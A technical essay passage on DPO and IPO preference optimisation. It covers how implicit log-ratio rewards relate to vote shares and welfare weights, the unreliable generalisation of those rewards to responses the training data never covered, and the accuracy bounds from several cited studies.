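Some developers draw new responses from the model during training. Calandriello and colleagues call this online IPO and show that at its optimum, the log-ratio measures win rates against the trained policy. Chen and colleagues study repeated rounds of training and find that the policy may never settle. Suppose that among three responses, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 75% of the votes. If the developer retrains to the optimum in each round, uses only the latest model's responses and keeps a uniform reference policy, their formula implies that the policy oscillates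 whenever β is below about 0.14. The auditor's measurements would then depend on the round in which training stopped.

### Welfare claims that a vote share supports

IPO's weights are easier to find than DPO's because a pooled win rate is the average of individual win rates, whereas the reward that DPO fits to pooled choices is not generally an average of individual rewards. If an auditor uses each group's own win rates in place of its utilities, and the mix of people is the same for every pair, IPO's implicit reward is exactly a weighted sum whose weights are the groups' shares of the labels.

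The two prompts for the two-type population illustrate this. On the first, the majority gains 1 and the minority loses 4. On the second, they gain 0.1 and lose 0.4. Each group's own vote share minus ½ gives the coefficients, and the pooled vote share minus ½ gives the right-hand sides:

0.2311w₁ − 0.4820w₂ = 0.0171

0.0250w₁ − 0.0987w₂ = −0.0121.

The solution is a weight of 0.70 for the majority and 0.30 for the minority, which are their shares of the population. With DPO's gaps and the groups' utilities, no pair of weights satisfied both prompts.

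An auditor could use this method to check whether a group's labels counted in proportion to its size. A group that supplied 2% of the labels would have a weight of 0.02. A win rate gives each person at most one vote, however much that person gains or loses, so these are not welfare weights. On the first prompt, a unit lost by a minority member counts about half as much as a unit gained by a majority member, while on the second the two count almost equally. The auditor would also need to know how each group chooses, which anonymous records do not show.

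A vote share can support a claim about total welfare if the auditor makes further assumptions. Aouad and colleagues show in their work on the sign estimator that, with two responses and symmetric disagreement, the winner has the higher mean utility. If everyone has the same utilities and follows the Bradley–Terry model, IPO ranks the responses correctly, but the gaps between them do not measure the size of the benefits.

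Without symmetry or shared utilities, there are only worst-case guarantees. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a normalised Borda score that is the same as the win rate against μ. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) limits the welfare lost by choosing the response with the highest such score. If people's choices follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings, the best response's average utility is at most

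s(1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ)

times that of the Borda winner. Here s measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. The limit is about 2.2 when s is 1 and 10 when s is 10, and it still applies when people compare some pairs more often than others. Sharper choices weaken the guarantee because they hide more of the differences in strength. A ratio of average utilities also needs a zero point, which people's preferences do not supply.

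The win rates are also hard to estimate. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang prove that the error shrinks as more people provide labels, but their bound gets worse as the rarest response becomes less likely under μ. A language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses, so a bound of this kind guarantees little.

### The four-response example

Azar and colleagues also give an example in which DPO and IPO choose different responses. It has four responses, y₁ to y₄, and a uniform reference policy. The table shows the share of people who choose each response over each of the others, followed by two quantities calculated from these shares, assuming people compare all pairs equally often.

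| | Against y₁ | Against y₂ | Against y₃ | Against y₄ | Total wins | Fitted Bradley–Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 50% | 99% | 25% | 25% | 1.99 | 0 |
| y₂ | 1% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 1.51 | −0.52 |
| y₃ | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1.75 | −0.26 |
| y₄ | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 2.75 | 0.85 |

Azar and colleagues report that at a β of 0.1, IPO picks y₄, which beats every other response, while DPO picks y₁. They explain that y₁ beats y₂ with a probability of 99%, which heavily skews DPO towards y₁.

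The calculation does not support the claim about DPO. The fitted reward of y₄ is 0.85 higher than that of y₁, so at β = 0.1 DPO's optimal policy would produce y₄ more than 99.9% of the time. IPO's optimal policy would produce it about 78% of the time. Averaging the log-odds directly, as in the general ΨPO objective, also ranks y₄ first, at 0.82 compared with 0.60 for y₁.

A different μ would not explain the disagreement either. If both responses in each pair come independently from μ, the fitted rewards satisfy

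Σ μ(y′) σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = W(y).

This is the earlier result about total wins, with each opponent weighted by its probability under μ. The left side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher win rate always has a higher fitted reward. With unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, DPO and IPO therefore rank the responses in the same order, and only the sizes of the gaps differ.

The reported result could come from a small sample or from an uneven choice of pairs. If people compared y₁ with y₂ more than about 22 times as often as each of the other pairs, DPO would put y₁ first and IPO would still put y₄ first. Azar and colleagues do not describe such an imbalance. Early stopping is a less likely explanation, because ordinary gradient descent from the reference policy would raise y₄ fastest from the start. Azar and colleagues added the example after their November 2023 preprint,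 and their main argument about unanimous labels does not depend on it.

### Comparisons on language models

Calandriello and colleagues, who included most of IPO's inventors, compared online versions of IPO and DPO on a summarisation task. They trained a policy with 770 million parameters, using a preference model with 3 billion parameters to judge new pairs of summaries. They tested the best version of each method on 2,000 prompts at a time, with PaLM 2 choosing between the summaries.

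| Comparison | Share won by the first method | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| IPO against DPO | 60.8% | 3.8 points |
| IPO against reinforcement learning | 79.1% | 1.2 points |
| DPO against reinforcement learning | 72.7% | 2.0 points |

The standard deviations cover nine comparisons between three training runs of each method. The result favours IPO but does not test IPO's remedy for unanimous labels, because the preference model supplied a probability for each pair instead of a single vote. DPO therefore had a finite target unless the probability was exactly 0 or 1.

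When the researchers also varied β, the two methods performed similarly at small values, but IPO's score fell faster as β grew. Calandriello and colleagues attribute this to IPO's stronger regularisation. The difference in units probably contributes too. For a vote close to 50%, DPO's implicit reward gap is about four times IPO's, so the same β keeps an IPO policy much closer to the reference policy. The best values of β were 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO. At a vote share of 80%, these give almost the same log-ratio gap (0.30 for IPO and 0.28 for DPO), but for a unanimous vote IPO's gap would be 0.5 and DPO's would have no limit. Comparing the two methods at the same β could therefore be misleading.

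*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) compared the original offline versions of DPO and IPO on a puzzle benchmark, with 86,000 preference pairs. DPO needed a larger β to stay stable, while IPO's accuracy varied less with β. The evidence on generalisation is unclear. According to the main text, IPO did better than the starting model even on puzzles unlike those in training, but according to a figure caption, neither method improved generalisation.

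These experiments measure summary quality and the accuracy of puzzle solutions. A developer might reasonably choose IPO based on these results, but an auditor would still have to interpret its log-ratios as differences in vote shares.

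## Responses the training data did not cover

IPO keeps the reward gap finite on a pair that people compared, but people compare only a tiny fraction of the responses a language model could produce. An auditor can still compute an implicit reward for any of the others, because the trained policy and the reference policy both give every response a probability. The implicit reward of a response nobody judged depends on how training ran and on how the network generalises from other responses.

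### One comparison among three responses

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and β is 1. People compare only A and B, and choose A 73% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when A's implicit reward is 1 higher than B's, which makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B. C's probability does not appear in the loss, so all policies with this ratio between A and B fit the choices equally well, whatever probability they give C.

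| C's probability | A's implicit reward | B's implicit reward | C's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.58 | −0.42 | −2.30 |
| 20% | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0 |
| 90% | −1.70 | −2.70 | 1.50 |

The welfare weights vary just as widely. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B to group 1 only, and C is worth 1 more than B to group 2 only. Group 1's weight is then A's implicit reward minus B's, which is 1 in every row. Group 2's weight is C's implicit reward minus B's, which is −1.89 in the first row, 0.62 in the second and 4.20 in the third.

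IPO also leaves C's probability undetermined, although for these choices it sets the gap between A and B at 0.23. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has only one optimum if the sampling distribution μ covers exactly the responses that the reference policy can produce. In this example μ leaves out C, so the theorem does not apply.

The details of the training method determine where the policy ends up. If the policy has one adjustable number per response, ordinary gradient descent raises A's number, lowers B's by the same amount, and leaves C's unchanged. C's implicit reward is then exactly halfway between the other two, so the auditor finds a weight of 0.5 for group 2, regardless of how much group 2 likes or dislikes C.

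People do not have to compare every pair directly. If they had also compared B with C, the Bradley–Terry model would give the gap between A and C as the sum of the other two gaps. Pukdee and colleagues therefore identify the connectivity of the comparisons as one of two factors that determine how many labels a developer needs. A dataset with one pair per prompt leaves all but two of the possible responses to each prompt unconnected.

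### Distance from the reference policy

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective should discourage a policy from moving probability to C without a reason, but DPO applies the penalty only through the compared pairs. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that a policy can fit those pairs well and still have infinite KL divergence from the reference policy.

The result for DPO assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true rewards are bounded, and that the compared responses come from the reference policy. It also assumes that the learnt rewards have a mean squared error of at most ε on such responses. The result applies when the reference policy gives some response a probability of zero.

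The proof uses three responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy never produces C. In the policy that Song and colleagues construct, the implicit rewards of A and B are both too low by √ε. This multiplies the probabilities of A and B by exp(−√ε/β), and C receives the rest. With an ε of 0.01 and a β of 0.1, the two rewards are each wrong by only 0.1 and the difference between them is exactly right, yet C gets 63% of the probability. Since the reference policy never produces C, the policy's KL divergence from it is infinite.

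For IPO, Song and colleagues show that the same thing can happen even if the policy exactly minimises the loss on unlimited data. (Their printed formula sets the log-ratio gap between A and B to p/β, where p is the share of people who choose A. Their loss actually gives (p − ½)/β, but the argument works either way.)

These results show that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. A language model also gives every response a probability above zero, so the divergence is finite. Song and colleagues prove that DPO approaches the best policy if no policy can make any response more than C_glo times as likely as the reference policy does. The shortfall in the RLHF objective is then at most proportional to C_glo × √ε. But one response in an earlier example had a log-probability of −124 under the reference policy. Such a response makes C_glo at least 10⁵³, which is too large for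 the guarantee to be useful in practice.

Rare responses can therefore have badly wrong rewards with little effect on average accuracy. Suppose the reference policy produces a response once in 10,000 times, and its implicit reward is 10 too high. This error adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error. If all responses are equally good and β is 1, the trained policy will produce that response 69% of the time.

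Two-stage RLHF has more protection because it applies the KL penalty to responses that the policy generates. If the explicit reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy cannot exceed 2R/β, even though the scores of unjudged responses are still guesses.

Song and colleagues add a similar penalty to DPO in hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). In a summarisation test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44% to 51%. The penalty makes the policy safer to use but contains no information about what people think of unjudged responses. In the three-response example, a very small penalty would give C a probability of 22% and group 2 a weight of 0.73, whereas gradient descent without the penalty gave group 2 a weight of 0.5 from the same choices.

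### Generalisation through shared parameters

In a real network, the same parameters produce the probabilities of all responses. A label on one pair therefore changes the implicit rewards of many others. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose features lie on a straight line, with B halfway between A and C. People compare only A and B. The true rewards are 1 for A, 5.5 for B and 10 for C. (As printed, the example gives C the lowest reward, which contradicts its conclusion, so these numbers swap the two feature weights.)

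A policy that is linear in the features must put C 4.5 above B, the same gap as between B and A. With equal reference probabilities and a β of 1, B's probability falls from 33% to 1%, although people almost always preferred it, and C's rises to 99%. According to Song and colleagues, this kind of extrapolation can explain why DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected response less likely.

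The extrapolation is correct here because the true reward is also linear. Suppose instead that A, B and C have 100, 200 and 300 words, and people like 200 words best. A policy that learns a linear rule about length from A and B will still put C 4.5 above B. An auditor who treats this gap as a preference will conclude that people want longer answers, but the gap only shows how the policy extrapolated from A and B.

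Song and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true reward. In one, 100 responses had 16 features each, and the true reward was linear in those features. They generated 10,000 labels on pairs from the first 50 responses and left the best response out of the data. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model made the best response more likely and the preferred responses in the data less likely.

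In another simulation, 500 responses shared no features, and the 10,000 labels covered only half of them. The true rewards ranged from −10 to 10. Song and colleagues report that DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered responses and could favour bad ones over the best one. The labels cannot explain the rise, because with one number per response and a uniform reference policy, ordinary gradient descent would slightly lower the probability of every uncovered response, as it does for C in the first example. The rise probably comes from something else in the setup, such as the optimiser or the starting point.

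Both simulations tracked probabilities, so they show which responses gained from training but not whether the reward gaps were the right size.

### Accuracy on new responses

With real language models, researchers usually measure how often the better of two new responses has the higher implicit reward. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit and explicit reward models. They trained both kinds from the same six language models (between 1 and 8 billion parameters), on the same data and with the same Bradley–Terry loss, so the two kinds differed only in how they calculated the reward. An explicit model applies a linear function to the network's internal representation of the whole response, while an implicit model uses the log-ratio.

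The researchers trained one set of models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, and another on RewardMATH, a dataset of maths solutions. To test the effect of wording alone, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. The table gives average accuracy over the six language models, with three training runs for each.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
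|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better on new chat pairs and much better on maths from another benchmark, where the implicit models were barely above chance. But when models trained on chat were tested on maths and code, the implicit ones were about 10 percentage points more accurate. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this advantage to future work.

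The lower accuracy on new chat pairs agrees with earlier studies. Razin and colleagues cite three, including a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues on the limited generalisation of DPO's implicit reward, which found that implicit models tend to generalise worse. The DPO models that Liu, Liu and Cohan trained did better in absolute terms, with accuracy over 70%. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* as showing that methods such as DPO often improve preference accuracy only modestly.

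Razin and colleagues isolated the effect of wording in a simpler experiment. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree. They then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrased responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

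An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing. Training had raised the reward for agreement in one wording and lowered it, relative to disagreement, in another. An auditor who scored the paraphrases would get the wrong sign for the feature weight on agreement. The log-ratios would still correctly describe how training had changed the policy's probabilities, but they would not measure what people preferred.

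### Competition between tokens

Razin and colleagues explain these results by working out how one training label changes the reward of a new response. For simplicity they hold the network's internal representations fixed and train only the final layer. In an explicit model, a label changes the new response's reward in proportion to

h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)),

where h is the internal representation of a prompt and response. The reward rises if the new response is more similar to the chosen response than to the rejected one. Because these representations capture meaning to a considerable extent, a paraphrase of the chosen response usually gains.

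In an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term still depends on the similarity of the two tokens' contexts, but this is multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. The coefficient starts at 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. The probability of each token in the other's context is then subtracted, and the overlap between the two contexts' probability distributions is added (the two probabilities of each possible token, multiplied together and summed over all tokens).

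Suppose that in both contexts the model gives "agree" a probability of 0.5, "concur" 0.4 and "object" 0.1. The overlap is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If the chosen and new responses both have "agree", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42. If the new response has "concur" instead, it is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. Although the two words mean the same thing, they are alternatives for the same place in the sentence, so a label for one can count against the other.

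Conversely, if training on a rejected response makes "never" less likely after "No,", other ways to finish the sentence become more likely, including ones that also express disagreement. Paraphrases of the chosen response can then lose reward while paraphrases of the rejected one gain it.

Razin and colleagues prove a stronger result for responses of a single token. In the final layer, each token has its own row of numbers, and training on a label changes only the rows of the two tokens compared. The reward gap between two tokens that never appeared in training therefore stays at zero, and the implicit model's accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50% however long it trains. These tokens are like response C in the first example. An explicit model trained on the same data can rank them correctly if its internal representations separate good responses from bad ones.

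The proof covers a much simpler case than a real chatbot, but the experiments trained all the parameters and used responses of ordinary length. Implicit rewards may generalise better to new prompts than to new wording in the responses. Razin and colleagues note that Im and Li proved, under similar conditions, that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts when the possible responses stay the same.

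An auditor can check for this problem by paraphrasing each response in several ways and estimating the weights again. If the weights change a lot while the meaning stays the same, they partly reflect the wording.

### Other explanations for the accuracy gap

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can recognise correct responses without becoming much better at producing them. This counts against some researchers' suggestion that implicit models do worse because they also have to learn to write good responses, which is often harder than recognising them, as with mathematical proofs. An implicit model can give every correct response a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With a δ of 1 and a β of 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy had a one-in-a-trillion chance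 of giving a correct answer, the trained policy's chance would be at most about one in 45 million.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training on correct and incorrect routes, the implicit models recognised the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for explicit models, but generated no correct routes themselves.

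Razin and colleagues also tested whether two differences in how the models calculate rewards explained the gap in accuracy. An implicit model uses the internal representations at every token, while an explicit model uses only the representation of the whole response. An implicit model also subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. They trained explicit models on the representations at every token and implicit models without a reference policy, but neither change accounted for the gap.

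They also tested a reward model that is prompted with a question about whether a response is good, with the probability of "Yes" used as the reward. It led to the same main conclusions as the explicit models. This suggests that the weakness comes from scoring a response by the probability of its own words, since a language model can score responses more reliably by answering a separate question about them.

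### Correct order and correct size

Accuracy depends only on the signs of reward gaps, and those signs do not determine welfare weights. In the earlier two-group example, the true reward gap of C over B is 0.4. Suppose that C did not appear in the training data, and that the measured gap is still positive but may be wrong.

| Measured gap, C over B | Group 1's weight | Group 2's weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
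| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

C ranks above B in every row, as it should, so an accuracy test on this pair could not distinguish between the three results.

Razin and colleagues measured the average size of the gaps and found larger ones in explicit models. Larger gaps can make reinforcement learning easier, but the researchers divided each gap by the standard deviation of the model's rewards, so the figures cannot show whether the gaps match people's preferences. A model can also produce large gaps without reliably identifying the better response. When explicit models trained on maths judged chat and code, their accuracy was 50.5%, but the average gap was still 0.76 standard deviations.

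### Guarantees from limited data

Wills and colleagues give guarantees for the order of responses. They define contextual preference accuracy as how often training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, with half credit for no change. This is the accuracy of the implicit reward's sign, averaged over people's choices. They show that it falls short of the best achievable accuracy by at most

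√2 × √(excess loss),

where the excess loss is the amount by which the average DPO loss exceeds the lowest value that any method of predicting choices could reach. If the excess loss is 0.005, the shortfall is at most 10 percentage points.

A small excess loss is weaker evidence that the reward gaps are the right size. If 99% of people prefer one response and the policy's implicit reward predicts 99.9%, the excess loss on that pair is about 0.014, and the reward gap is 6.9 when it should be 4.6. If people are evenly split and the policy predicts 58%, the excess loss is about the same, but the gap is wrong by only 0.3. The largest errors in the reward gap can therefore occur on pairs where people agree most.

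Part of the excess loss can remain even with unlimited data and a network of any size, because people's odds may not multiply as the Bradley–Terry model requires. Wills and colleagues call the mismatch in log-odds the curl. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, the model requires odds of 6 to 1 for A over C. If they are actually 4 to 1, the curl is log 2 + log 3 − log 4, or about 0.41. The average squared curl over random sets of three responses is zero exactly when the choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. Wills and colleagues prove that the lowest excess loss DPO can reach is at most the sum of a term for this average and a term for the network's limits. Under further assumptions, it is also at least a positive constant times the average.

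Their finite-sample bounds account for a third source of error, the limited number of labels. The bounds apply to networks whose scores stay within fixed limits, which ordinary DPO does not impose. They also apply to pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs, so they do not cover responses drawn differently.

Song and colleagues use an existing bound on the error in the size of the reward gaps. If the true reward is bounded and the model can represent it, the bound on the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of labels. Four times as many labels halve the limit on the typical error. But the bound also grows with the logarithm of the number of different rewards the model can represent. For a network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, counting the possible settings gives a logarithm of about 80 billion. With tens of thousands of labels, the bound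 is far too loose to be informative.

Even a tight bound would apply only to the average gap on pairs like those in the data. If a policy's responses are up to 20 times as likely as they were in the data, then under Song and colleagues' argument the typical error could be 20 times as large. An error of 0.05 could become 1, while the gaps that determined the weights in the two-group example were only 0.4. The auditor could reduce this uncertainty by asking people to compare these responses, in connected sets for each prompt, and checking the implicit reward gaps against their choices.
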